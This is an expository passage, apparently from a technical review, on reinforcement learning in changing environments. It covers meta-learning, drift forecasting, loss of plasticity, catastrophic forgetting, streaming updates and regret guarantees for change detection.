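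In all eight families of simulated robot tasks tested, PLATO had a higher average return outside the training range than five earlier methods, and it remained competitive inside the range. One weakness is that the policy learns from imagined steps using a value estimate trained only on real ones. For an unfamiliar latent, that estimate must also extrapolate, and the weight doesn't measure its error. PLATO also prepares a policy only for more extreme versions of familiar tasks. A robot whose recordings vary only in payload would still be unprepared for a reversed motor.

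## What happens when the policy keeps learning after deployment?

A policy that keeps learning can in principle cope with changes that its training didn't include, but in practice it needs far more data than a policy that infers the context. The updates may also overwrite skills the policy will need again (catastrophic forgetting) and, over a long run, make the network worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

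Suppose a four-legged robot breaks a leg and has never learned a three-legged gait. With online updating, the robot varies its movements slightly, and each update makes the variations that earned more reward more likely. After enough updates, it may learn to walk on three legs. The robot has to measure its own reward outside the simulator to do this, and it will probably fall many times while learning.

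### Starting weights that are easy to change

In 2017 Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which reduces the number of updates a new task requires. MAML meta-trains the starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps adapt the policy. If $\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ is the loss in context $c$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\big) \Big].$$

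Domain randomisation minimises the average loss before any update, whereas MAML minimises the average loss after one.

The cart whose motor may be reversed illustrates how MAML differs from domain randomisation. Suppose the policy commands "right" with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight. Before any update, every $\theta$ earns 0.5 per step on average, so all values are equally good under domain randomisation. The policy then takes one gradient step of size 8 after experiencing the actual wiring. If it starts at $q = 0.5$, it moves to 0.88 with normal wiring and 0.12 with reversed wiring, and earns 0.88 per step either way. If it starts at $q = 0.95$, where the curve is nearly flat, it hardly moves and earns 0.52 on average. MAML therefore favours $q = 0.5$, where a gradient step changes the policy most.

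Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated robots that had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. One gradient step, based on 20 to 40 episodes, markedly improved the policy, but the task stayed the same during each test.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues adapted the idea to changing tasks in 2018. Their agent updated its weights on data from one task, and meta-training scored the updated agent on the next task in the sequence. This favours updates that both anticipate and correct for the change. In one test, a simulated six-legged robot gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. In another, simulated robots wrestled opponents that improved from round to round. The meta-trained agents adapted with less data than agents that only reacted to each change.

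Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) updated a model of the robot's dynamics instead of its policy. After each time step, they adjusted the model with a gradient update on the robot's most recent movements, and a planner used the adjusted model to choose the next action. Every movement shows whether the model's prediction was right, so the updates don't have to wait for informative rewards. After training on about half an hour of data from each of three surfaces, a small six-legged robot coped with a missing leg, a slope and a payload.

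Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, object that methods meta-trained to adapt quickly need practice tasks that represent the ones they will meet later. Real environments don't guarantee this, because the range of tasks can change. Meta-training therefore speeds up adaptation but gives up some of the generality that makes online updating attractive.

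### Training ahead of drift

An update always uses data from the past, so under steady drift the policy is always slightly out of date. Chandak and colleagues (2020) proposed to correct this by forecasting:

1. Estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, by giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would choose more often.
2. Fit a trend to these estimates.
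3. Extend the trend to the next episode, and adjust the policy to raise the forecast.

Suppose that by these estimates the robot's striding gait would have earned 10, 8 and 6 in the last three episodes, while shuffling would have earned 4, 4.5 and 5. Striding has the better average and was still ahead in the latest episode. But with a straight line fitted to the estimates $J_1, J_2, J_3$, the forecast for the next episode is

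$$\hat J_4 = -\tfrac{2}{3} J_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} J_2 + \tfrac{4}{3} J_3,$$

which gives 4 for striding and 5.5 for shuffling. The robot should therefore switch gaits before striding becomes the worse choice. The oldest episode has a negative weight because, for a given latest return, a better past implies a steeper decline.

The method works only if past behaviour was varied enough for the first step and the trend continues. Chandak and colleagues tested it on a recommender system with drifting user interests, a task with a moving goal, and simulated insulin dosing, and it outperformed methods that did not look ahead. It did less well in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which varied the rewarded direction of movement for three simulated robots as a sine wave. On HalfCheetah, the method scored between −83 and −85, only one to three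 points better than fine-tuning on the latest data.

Lee and colleagues instead forecast the changing quantity itself and trained the policy in a learned model of the coming episode. Their method scored about −20 on HalfCheetah. MBPO, which also trains in a learned model but makes no forecast, scored between −21 and −25, so most of the gain there came from having a model. Forecasting seems to have mattered more on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, where their method scored between 0.6 and 2.8 while MBPO stayed near or below zero.

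### An ant that loses the ability to learn

All these methods assume that a network can learn from the thousandth change as well as from the first. Dohare and colleagues tested this on a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, which had to move forwards quickly and efficiently. They drew a new coefficient of friction between 0.02 and 2 at the first episode boundary after every 2 million steps. That many steps would take more than five hours on a robot that acts 100 times a second, as RMA's did, so the agent had ample time to relearn its gait.

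The agent learned from fresh data with PPO, and the table shows the results over 100 runs. The last three versions all use the tuned form of Adam, the rule that sets the size of each weight update.

| Version of PPO | Results as friction changed |
|---|---|
| Standard | Good until the first change, then worse and worse |
| Tuned Adam | Much better, but a substantial decline after the first two changes |
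| L2 regularisation | Largely kept its ability to learn |
| Continual backpropagation with slight L2 regularisation | Little or no loss of plasticity |

Standard PPO collapsed even when the researchers held friction constant, so the changes in friction were not the only cause. It improved for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent changes its own data whenever its behaviour changes, so its network trains on shifting data even in a fixed environment. During the collapse, the agent forgot a good gait and then could not relearn one.

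Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. Many units became dormant, the remaining units duplicated one another, and the weights grew. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every input the network receives, the unit becomes dormant. No gradient passes through it, so its incoming weights stop changing and it can't recover by ordinary learning. Most of the ant's units became dormant this way. Large weights also tend to slow learning, and duplicated units leave the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

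Adam contributes to the damage because of how it scales updates. It divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, $v$. With the usual settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9%. Suppose $v$ is 1, $m$ is near 0, and the gradient jumps to 100 and stays there, as it might when friction changes. After ten steps,

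$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} \approx \frac{65}{10} = 6.5,$$

so each weight moves by 6.5 times the nominal step size. The tuned version keeps 99% of both averages. The same ratio is then only 0.3 after ten steps, and it can't exceed 1. Tuning removes these violent updates, but the ant's decline under tuned Adam shows that they were only part of the problem.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, prevented the decline on its own only when the penalty was strong. This kept the weights so small that the agent learned only a mediocre gait. L2 regularisation also didn't fully prevent the decline on the two-legged Walker.

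Continual backpropagation replaces the least useful units during training. It measures the usefulness $u$ of a unit with output $h$ and outgoing weights $w_k$ by a running average,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|.$$

A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until it has learned something. It also protects new units from replacement for 10,000 updates. With 256 units per layer and a replacement rate of one in 10,000, each layer replaces about one unit every 39 updates. Dohare and colleagues report results only for the algorithm combined with a small L2 penalty, because without the penalty the ant's performance depended too much on the exact settings.

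The experiments ran for up to 100 million steps, compared with about 3 million in typical studies. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear when a network learns only a few tasks. A robot that updates its policy after a single breakdown may therefore never lose plasticity, but a traffic-signal controller that learns for years might.

### Gradual change and instability

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the ant's sudden jumps in friction make plasticity loss look more common than it is. In one experiment in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026), a small network had to memorise a random label for each handwritten digit, and each new task assigned new labels. After 50 abrupt switches, the network's accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance.

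They then blended each set of labels into the next. With a single halfway stage, accuracy still declined, but by less. With 50 small stages, it stayed almost perfect. They explain this by treating the loss as a landscape over the network's weights, where training has brought the network to the bottom of a valley. A slight change in the task moves the valley slightly, so the network is still on its slopes and can descend to the new bottom. A sudden change can leave the network in an unrelated part of the landscape, where the nearest valley may be a poor solution.

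Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can follow a moving valley through an arbitrarily large total change if each stage is small enough and training settles before the next. Their experiments involved only images and text. In reinforcement learning, it is harder for training to settle because the agent's behaviour keeps changing the data. The ant collapsed even at constant friction, so keeping environmental changes small doesn't guarantee stable learning. Dohare and colleagues also observed plasticity loss in a small prediction task whose inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time.

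Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested reinforcement learning under gradual change. They altered the body mass of four simulated robots every ten episodes, following a noisy sine wave, and in a separate navigation task they varied how often the agent's actions slipped. They compared methods that restore plasticity with methods that protect existing knowledge. The first group used continual backpropagation or reset the network's last layer halfway through training. The second included elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier experience.

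The protective methods earned higher returns on all the robots and in the navigation task. The best results came from synaptic consolidation, which keeps a chain of copies of the weights that change at different speeds. Ordinary learning changes the fastest copy, $\theta_1$, and each copy also pulls on its neighbours:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \eta\,(\theta_2 - \theta_1).$$

A brief disturbance alters $\theta_1$, but $\theta_2$ soon pulls it back, whereas a lasting change gradually moves the whole chain. Chains of six or nine copies worked better than chains of three, and enlarging the ordinary networks did not produce the same gain. Under large changes in mass, consolidation worked best when Chua and colleagues applied it to successor features, which separate predictions of the situations an agent will encounter from the reward those situations bring.

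Chua and colleagues conclude that instability, rather than lost plasticity, is the main obstacle under continuous change. They did not directly measure plasticity, the networks' ability to keep learning, so their results show only which remedies raised returns.

The studies' results are compatible because their experiments differ. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment, each level of friction lasted for at least 2,000 episodes and then jumped, possibly to the other end of a hundredfold range. The agent had time to specialise completely and then had to undo much of what it had learned, repeatedly. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, the mass changed after ten episodes, usually by a little, and later returned to similar values, so knowledge of earlier conditions was still useful and erasing it hurt performance. Their base algorithm for the robots, TD3, also normally reuses a large store of past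 experience, whereas PPO keeps very little. According to Dohare and colleagues, a large store can hide the effect of new data.

Resetting units therefore seems most useful in long runs with large jumps, while protecting weights seems most useful when conditions drift or recur. Training a fresh network on the same recent data can help distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting. If the fresh network learns the data faster, the old one has lost plasticity. If both learn equally well but the old one does badly whenever earlier conditions return, it is forgetting.

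### Keeping the policy steady for contexts that will return

Catastrophic forgetting can occur even if the agent is told the context. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2024) shows this in a grid of nine cells. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit. Sometimes the centre cell contains a trap that deducts 10 points, and the agent can see whether the trap is there. The best route goes through the centre and scores −3 when there is no trap, but goes around the centre and scores −5 when there is one.

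The agent first learned the short route. The trap then appeared for 12,000 rounds of training. When it disappeared, the agent no longer took the short route and needed about 2,000 rounds to relearn it. The same algorithm with a table instead of a network forgot nothing, because each of the 18 combinations of cell and trap had its own row, and an update changed only one row. A network uses the same weights for every situation, so learning to avoid the centre when the trap is present also changes what the agent does when there is no trap.

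Hamadanian and colleagues' method, Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), makes a network behave more like the table. It stores a sample of past situations. Before each update, it selects those whose context differs clearly from the current one, and then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; \text{recent data}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le \epsilon \;\text{ on the selected old situations},$$

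where $\theta_0$ are the weights before the update. The policy can change freely enough to learn the current context, but its action probabilities in the old ones have to stay almost the same. In the grid, LCPO took the short route again almost as soon as the trap disappeared.

LCPO's constraint keeps the policy close to what it would do now in an old situation, rather than to what it did at the time. Some stored actions date from early training, when the agent was still bad at the task, and copying them would bring back old mistakes. However, if a context ends before the agent has mastered it, LCPO will preserve a half-learned policy until that context returns.

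Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on five simulated control tasks with varying wind and on a computer-systems task with real workloads. In the systems task, the agent had to limit delays caused by slow machines. The table gives the longest typical delays, so lower is better. The ideal agent trained beforehand on all the conditions, in any order and as often as needed.

| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
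|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| A2C, fresh data only | 1,716 | 604 |
| SAC, stored experience | 1,854 | 644 |
| MBCD, separate policies for detected regimes | 1,701 | 678 |
| Online EWC | 2,711 | 724 |
| Ideal agent | 984 | 509 |

LCPO came close to the ideal agent on the first workload. On the second, it did no better than A2C within the margin of error, so forgetting evidently did little harm there. In the wind tasks, LCPO had the best overall score among the agents that learned online.

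The competing methods failed for different reasons. MBCD starts a new policy whenever its model of the environment begins to predict badly, but smoothly varying wind has no clear change points. In some tests, MBCD created from three to seven policies depending only on the random seed. EWC requires choosing in advance how long to protect old knowledge, and no single setting suited all the wind patterns.

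LCPO doesn't need to detect change points, but it must observe the context and have a way to tell whether two contexts differ, such as the distance between two wind readings. It also assumes that the agent's actions don't influence the context. This suits measurable wind or the load on a server, but not a hidden fault such as a reversed motor. An encoder's estimate could perhaps replace the observed context, but it would depend on the agent's own movements, and its meaning could shift if the encoder kept learning too. LCPO needs little memory, since it still performed well in the wind tasks with 500 stored samples from runs of 8 to 20 million steps.

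### Half an hour of data from a two-legged robot

The ant needed millions of steps per change, which is impractical for most physical robots. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, reduced this by letting the robot practise in a learned model. Their robot, TRON 1, walks on two legs that end in points and weighs about 19 kg. It had trained in simulation with payloads of up to 3 kg and ordinary friction. They then gave it a 15 kg payload or put it on an oiled surface, and adapted it in three steps:

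1. The robot walked for about 30 minutes in the new condition, using 20 different policies saved during its original training.
2. These recordings adjusted a model of the robot's dynamics that had been learned in simulation.
3. The policy trained with PPO entirely inside the adjusted model, without further use of the robot.

The original policy failed all five real trials with the payload and all five on oil. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the payload and all five on oil. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but a change from complete failure to nearly complete success is unlikely to be due to chance.

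The results depended heavily on varied data. A model trained on recordings from one good policy had no examples of bad steps, and it predicted stable walking for a policy that actually fell at once. Training inside such a model rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. In a simulated test with the same total amount of data, the final score was 0.15 with recordings from one policy, 0.42 with recordings from 50, and 0.90 with recordings from 320. Dai and colleagues also limited each imagined run to two seconds. With 20-second runs, the model's errors accumulated, and success on a slippery floor fell from 94% to 13%.

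The robot can't measure some of the quantities its reward depends on, such as its forward speed and the forces on its feet. A second part of the model, trained in simulation, estimates them, so the policy can keep learning without extra sensors.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with history-based adaptation in simulation only. The table shows the percentage of ten-second walking commands that each policy completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

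| Method | Heavy payload | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a narrow range | 3 | 54 |
| Trained on a wide range | 0 | 0 |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70 | 95 |
| Trained on estimated physical parameters | 96 | 0 |
| Retrained in the learned model | 97 | 99 |

The policy trained on a wide range stayed up by walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. Estimating the physical parameters worked for the payload but not for floor friction, which was estimated at 0.89 instead of 0.25.

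With the heavy payload, retraining had a success rate 27 percentage points higher than RMA's, although RMA's results varied widely between runs. Retraining also nearly halved the error in following a commanded speed, from 0.44 to 0.24 m/s. On the slippery floor, the two methods were almost equal. However, RMA adapts in under a second without new recordings, while retraining needs half an hour of walking plus the time to train. Retraining therefore suits a lasting condition, such as a new tool bolted to the robot, but not a patch of oil the robot crosses in a few seconds.

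### Updating after every step

In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent updates its weights after each step using only that step's result, then discards the data. In principle this is the quickest way to respond to change, and it requires very little memory. But a single step is very noisy evidence, so one large update can ruin a good policy.

The update depends on the surprise at the latest step,

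$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of future reward. A positive $\delta$ means that the step turned out better than expected. The weights change by $\alpha\,\delta z$, where $z$ is a fading record of which weights influenced recent decisions. An optimiser called ObGD limits the step size to

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{\kappa\, \max(|\delta|, 1)\, \lVert z \rVert_1}.$$

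The absolute changes in all the weights then sum to at most $1/\kappa$, however surprising the step was. AdaptiveObGD also rescales each weight's change, as Adam does.

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested these methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk to a goal. After 500,000 steps of further learning under normal conditions, they disabled one leg, moved the goals sideways or changed the floor's friction. The robot then had 1.5 million steps to adapt. The table gives each method's highest success rate, then its average over the whole period, in per cent.

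| Method | Broken leg | Shifted goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no updates | 0–6 | 0 | 0 |
| Streaming with Adam | 19, 8 | 11, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Streaming with ObGD | 94, 64 | 81, 31 | 42, 11 |
| Streaming with AdaptiveObGD | 97, 75 | 66, 18 | 37, 10 |
| The same, with continual backpropagation | 92, 70 | 60, 25 | 34, 15 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 86, 54 | 85, 44 | 68, 28 |
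| PPO, updating in batches | 41, 11 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every method with bounded updates recovered far better than PPO. PPO did worse partly because it had to remain stable during the 500,000 normal steps. Without that period it could use larger updates, but it still reached only 49% with a broken leg. Layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network on a similar scale, helped most when the goals moved or the floor became slippery. After the goals moved, recovery came earliest with continual backpropagation, but this method did the most damage before the change, when there was nothing new to learn.

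The peak rates overstate how well the methods would perform in deployment, because each is the best of about 150 evaluations and a deployed robot would have no way to tell when to stop learning. The averages are lower partly because they include the period when the policy is still recovering. The slippery-floor result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the friction coefficient as −1.8, and a real coefficient can't be negative.

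Results were weaker for tasks that involve handling objects. When a robot arm had to push a cube to a shifted goal, its success rate reached 78%, then fell to around 20% as it kept learning. A humanoid with impaired joints improved its success rate at moving a box from 8% to at most 25%.

Vitchutripop and colleagues did not compare streaming with a policy that adapts using its history, but the difference in speed may be large. At 50 steps a second, 1.5 million steps would take more than eight hours. LocoFormer, with its weights fixed, recovered from a locked knee in two to three seconds, though it needed far broader training beforehand.

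### How long should an agent train between interactions?

Streaming methods update the policy once per step, while Dai and colleagues' robot stops for a long period of training. In most experiments the environment waits while the agent trains, so the agent loses nothing under either schedule, but real environments keep changing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box and needs one second for each policy update. If it observed the box every second and made one update each time, it would know where the box was heading but have a poorly trained policy. If it observed the box every three seconds and made three updates in between, its policy would be better trained, but it would predict the box's position less accurately.

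A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose that the loss from outdated information grows by $a$ for each second of training, and that the loss from an unfinished policy starts at $b$ and halves every second. The total after $\Delta$ seconds is

$$a\Delta + b\,2^{-\Delta},$$

which is smallest at

$$\Delta^* = \log_2 \frac{b \ln 2}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 10$, the agent should train for about 3.8 seconds between interactions. If the environment changes twice as fast, the best training time falls by exactly one second, to about 2.8. So the best training time is not very sensitive to the speed of change, as long as training makes quick progress.

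Lee and colleagues derive a more general version by minimising an upper bound on dynamic regret. One part of the bound grows with training time, because the forecast has to reach further ahead, and another shrinks as the policy improves. In one case they analyse, the best training time also depends on a logarithm of the ratio between the two. If longer gaps don't increase the total change, the bound is lowest when training takes all the available time.

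In one experiment, the environment changed at a fixed speed while the agent trained for one of five durations between episodes, from 38 to 190 gradient steps. The return was highest at 152 steps and lower with either shorter or longer training. The method assumes that after each episode the agent observes a noisy reading of whatever is changing, and it needs to know how quickly the environment changes to set the training schedule. An agent that has to learn the rate of change as it goes can't calculate the best training time in advance.

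## What can be guaranteed when the rate of change is unknown?

If an environment changes only a few times, an agent can in principle keep its average loss close to zero without knowing in advance when or how often it will change. No agent can do this if the environment keeps drifting unpredictably at a constant rate. These results are theorems about small problems. The guarantees for unknown rates of change are also weaker than they seemed in 2021, because researchers have since found an error in the proof for the best-known algorithm.

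### Two measures of change

Let $f_t(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, describe a run of $T$ steps by two numbers. One is $L$, the number of regimes. The other is the variation budget, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_\pi \left| f_t(\pi) - f_{t+1}(\pi) \right|.$$

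A road that closes for good adds one regime to $L$ and at most 1 to $\Delta$. Slow drift adds a regime at every step but hardly anything to $\Delta$. The best achievable dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with always following the best policy for the moment, is about

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{LT},\; \Delta^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} \right\},$$

leaving out logarithms, smaller terms and factors for the size of the problem.

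With a million steps and ten regimes, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the maximum possible reward. If the environment instead drifts by 0.001 per step, $\Delta$ is 1,000 and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 100,000, or 0.1 per step. At a constant drift of $v$ per step, $\Delta$ is about $vT$, so the regret is $v^{1/3}\,T$ and the average loss per step is $v^{1/3}$, however long the run. Making the drift eight times slower only halves this loss.

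The exponents come from a balance between learning and forgetting. A good learner in a fixed environment loses about $\sqrt n$ over $n$ steps. Suppose the agent discards everything it knows every $W$ steps. It then pays the learning cost $T/W$ times, which adds up to $T/\sqrt W$. Between restarts, some of its evidence is up to $W$ steps old, which costs roughly $\Delta W$ over the whole run. The total,

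$$\frac{T}{\sqrt W} + \Delta W,$$

is smallest at $W = (T/2\Delta)^{2/3}$, where it is proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In the drifting example the agent should restart about every 63 steps. It then loses about 0.19 per step, since the standard formula omits a constant factor.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. In outline, an adversary divides the run into stretches of $N$ steps and picks a new best action for each, with an advantage of only about $1/\sqrt N$. An agent needs about $N$ trials to detect an advantage that small, so it loses about $\sqrt N$ in reward per stretch. With stretches of 100 steps and an advantage of 0.1, the agent loses 10 per stretch. Over a million steps, it loses 100,000, and the adversary uses a budget of 1,000.

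For a given budget of total change, small, unpredictable jumps are the worst case for the agent. A drift that always runs in the same direction can use up the same budget, but an agent that can assume a trend may forecast the drift and lose less reward.

### Sliding windows, scheduled restarts and change detection

An agent with a sliding window learns only from the last $W$ steps. An agent with scheduled restarts erases what it has learned at fixed intervals, while one with change detection erases it only when the evidence suggests that the environment has changed.

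RestartQ-UCB, which Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, introduced, uses scheduled restarts. It keeps a table with an estimated return for every state, action and step of the episode. Each entry starts at the highest possible return and comes down as evidence accumulates, so the agent keeps trying an action until the evidence rules it out. At each restart, every entry goes back to the maximum. Between restarts, a bonus keeps the entries high enough to allow for changes since the last one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret is at most about

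$$S^{1/3} A^{1/3} \Delta^{1/3} H\, T^{2/3},$$

which exceeds Mao and colleagues' lower bound only by a factor of $H^{1/3}$. But engineers have to know $\Delta$ to set the schedule.

Fixed schedules are also inefficient when the environment changes in rare jumps. Wei and Luo note that fixed windows and regular restarts achieve regret of $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, even if $L$ is known. In the example with ten regimes, this is a regret of about 21,500 instead of 3,200. Because the agent doesn't know when the nine changes will come, its best schedule restarts about every 1,400 steps, or about 700 times. An agent that restarted exactly at each change would have to learn from scratch only ten times.

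### MASTER: learners on several timescales

Wei and Luo designed MASTER to detect changes without requiring $L$ or $\Delta$ as inputs. It runs a learning algorithm built for fixed environments and restarts that algorithm when it detects a change.

An agent can't detect every change from the rewards of its usual actions. Suppose a delivery robot stopped using a short road because of roadworks and now takes a detour. When the road reopens, the reward for taking the detour stays the same. The robot will discover the improvement only if it tries the road again, which it rarely does once it has settled on the detour.

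MASTER therefore keeps starting fresh copies of the learner, which have no reason to avoid the road. It divides the run into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a block of $2^n$ steps, one copy lasts for the whole block. For each shorter length $2^m$, MASTER divides the block into slots of that length and, with the usual settings, starts a copy in each slot with probability

$$\sqrt{2^m / 2^n}.$$

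A block of 1,024 steps contains, on average, two copies that last 256 steps, four that last 64 and eight that last 16, along with copies of other lengths. When several copies overlap, the shortest one acts and learns while the others pause. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and longer ones can detect smaller changes.

Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fires:

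- **Test 1:** a copy earns far more than the lowest optimistic estimate made since the block began, which suggests that something has improved.
- **Test 2:** the agent earns far less than the estimates predicted, which suggests that something has got worse.

Wei and Luo proved that MASTER achieves the optimal rate in MDPs with episodes and in bandit problems, the special case in which the state never changes and the agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. For MDPs without episodes, their theorem also requires a limit on how long the agent takes to travel between states.

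### Thresholds that short runs cannot reach

The paper contained no experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out what the constants in the theorem imply. To avoid reacting to noise, Test 1 fires only if the difference in average reward over a copy's $n$ steps is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt n},$$

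where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. In a run of a million steps, even a copy that lasts for the whole run and an error probability close to 1 give a threshold of about 15.6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1.

According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, the tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, which would take a robot that acts 100 times a second 143 days. The 1.24 billion figure comes from Test 1. The threshold for Test 2 is a third as high, and the same calculation gives about 80 million steps for that test alone. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a two-armed bandit, the minimum rises to 143 billion steps.

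The regret bound has the same weakness. For a million steps, the bound is at least 1.4 billion, although the agent can't lose more than a million. The bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $4 \times 10^{14}$, which would take the same robot over 100,000 years. The rate is optimal only as $T$ grows without limit.

### Testing for a change directly

Quickest change detection is a branch of statistics that aims to detect a change with as little delay as possible while keeping false alarms rare. One standard method, the generalised likelihood ratio test, considers every point $k$ at which a sequence of $n$ observations might have changed. It computes

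$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n}, \hat\mu_{1:n}),$$

where $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of observations $i$ to $j$ and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how badly the overall average describes each part. If the result exceeds a threshold for any $k$, the test declares a change.

If an action has succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts and its success rate then rises to 90%, the test detects the change after about 50 more attempts, given a typical threshold for a run of 50,000 episodes. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because the number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the change in success rate.

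In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues compared MASTER with such detectors on five-armed bandits, over runs of up to 100,000 steps and 4,000 repetitions. MASTER never declared a change in any setting and performed much like an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. When ten evenly spaced changes moved some of the arms' average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, the detectors declared between eight and nine changes on average. Their regret was consistently lower than MASTER's.

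The detectors were less reliable when the worst arm became the best by a margin of at most 0.05, and one detected only 1.2 of the ten changes on average. These misses had a limited effect, since an agent that misses a change of 0.05 loses at most 0.05 per step.

### An error in the proof, and a replacement with conditions

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports a more serious problem in Wei and Luo's proof. The proof uses the probability that a fresh copy starts at a given moment, given that the current block is still running. But a copy that detects a change ends the block early, so knowing that the block is still running gives information about which copies have started. The proof nevertheless treats the starts as independent random events. Gerogiannis and colleagues could not repair this step. MASTER may still achieve the claimed rate, but the published proof doesn't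 establish it.

Their own method, DARLING, also wraps around an ordinary learner. It runs probing episodes at regular intervals. In these it picks actions at random and uses the results only to test for change. It keeps a separate history of rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step, and restarts the learner if any of these histories shows a shift.

For abrupt changes in problems small enough to list in a table, they prove that the regret is at most about

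$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T},$$

where $N$ is the number of changes and $T$ now counts episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this rate. DARLING doesn't need to know $N$, but its guarantee requires that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes lie far enough apart for the agent to detect each one.

These conditions can be hard to meet. Suppose an agent has four actions and probes by acting randomly in every twentieth episode, and one probe in 100 reaches the rarest state. The agent then tests a given action in that state once every 8,000 episodes. If it needs 50 observations to detect a change there, the delay is 400,000 episodes. Random probing would also be a poor choice for a walking robot because it would make the robot fall.

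In simulation, DARLING earned more reward than every competing method on ten benchmarks, with up to 659 changes on average in 50,000 episodes. It also did well under gradual drift. Almost all these tests violated the assumptions of its theorem, so the theorem can't explain the results.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to nine kinds of bandit problem, where it again outperformed earlier methods, including some that were given the amount of change in advance. The paper also let the agent learn which actions to probe, which could shorten the delay in detecting changes. But the 2024 detectors without forced probing had done better than the one with it, so the benefits of probing don't always outweigh its drawbacks. The critique of MASTER and both replacements come from the same research group,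 so independent tests would make the comparison more convincing.

### What it costs not to know

For bandits, algorithms from 2019 achieve near-optimal regret without knowing the rate of change in advance. For MDPs, current algorithms either need conditions like DARLING's or have regret that grows faster. Mao and colleagues' Double-Restart Q-UCB learns the variation budget as it runs, but its regret bound has an extra term proportional to $T^{3/4}$. For a million steps, this term is about 32,000 before factors for problem size, ten times the 3,200 that an agent could achieve with ten regimes.

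In some problems, not knowing the rate of change unavoidably worsens performance. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies bandits with noiseless rewards, where one trial reveals an arm's current value. An agent needs to try each of the $A$ arms only once if their values never change, but it has to keep checking the arms it isn't using if one of them might improve.

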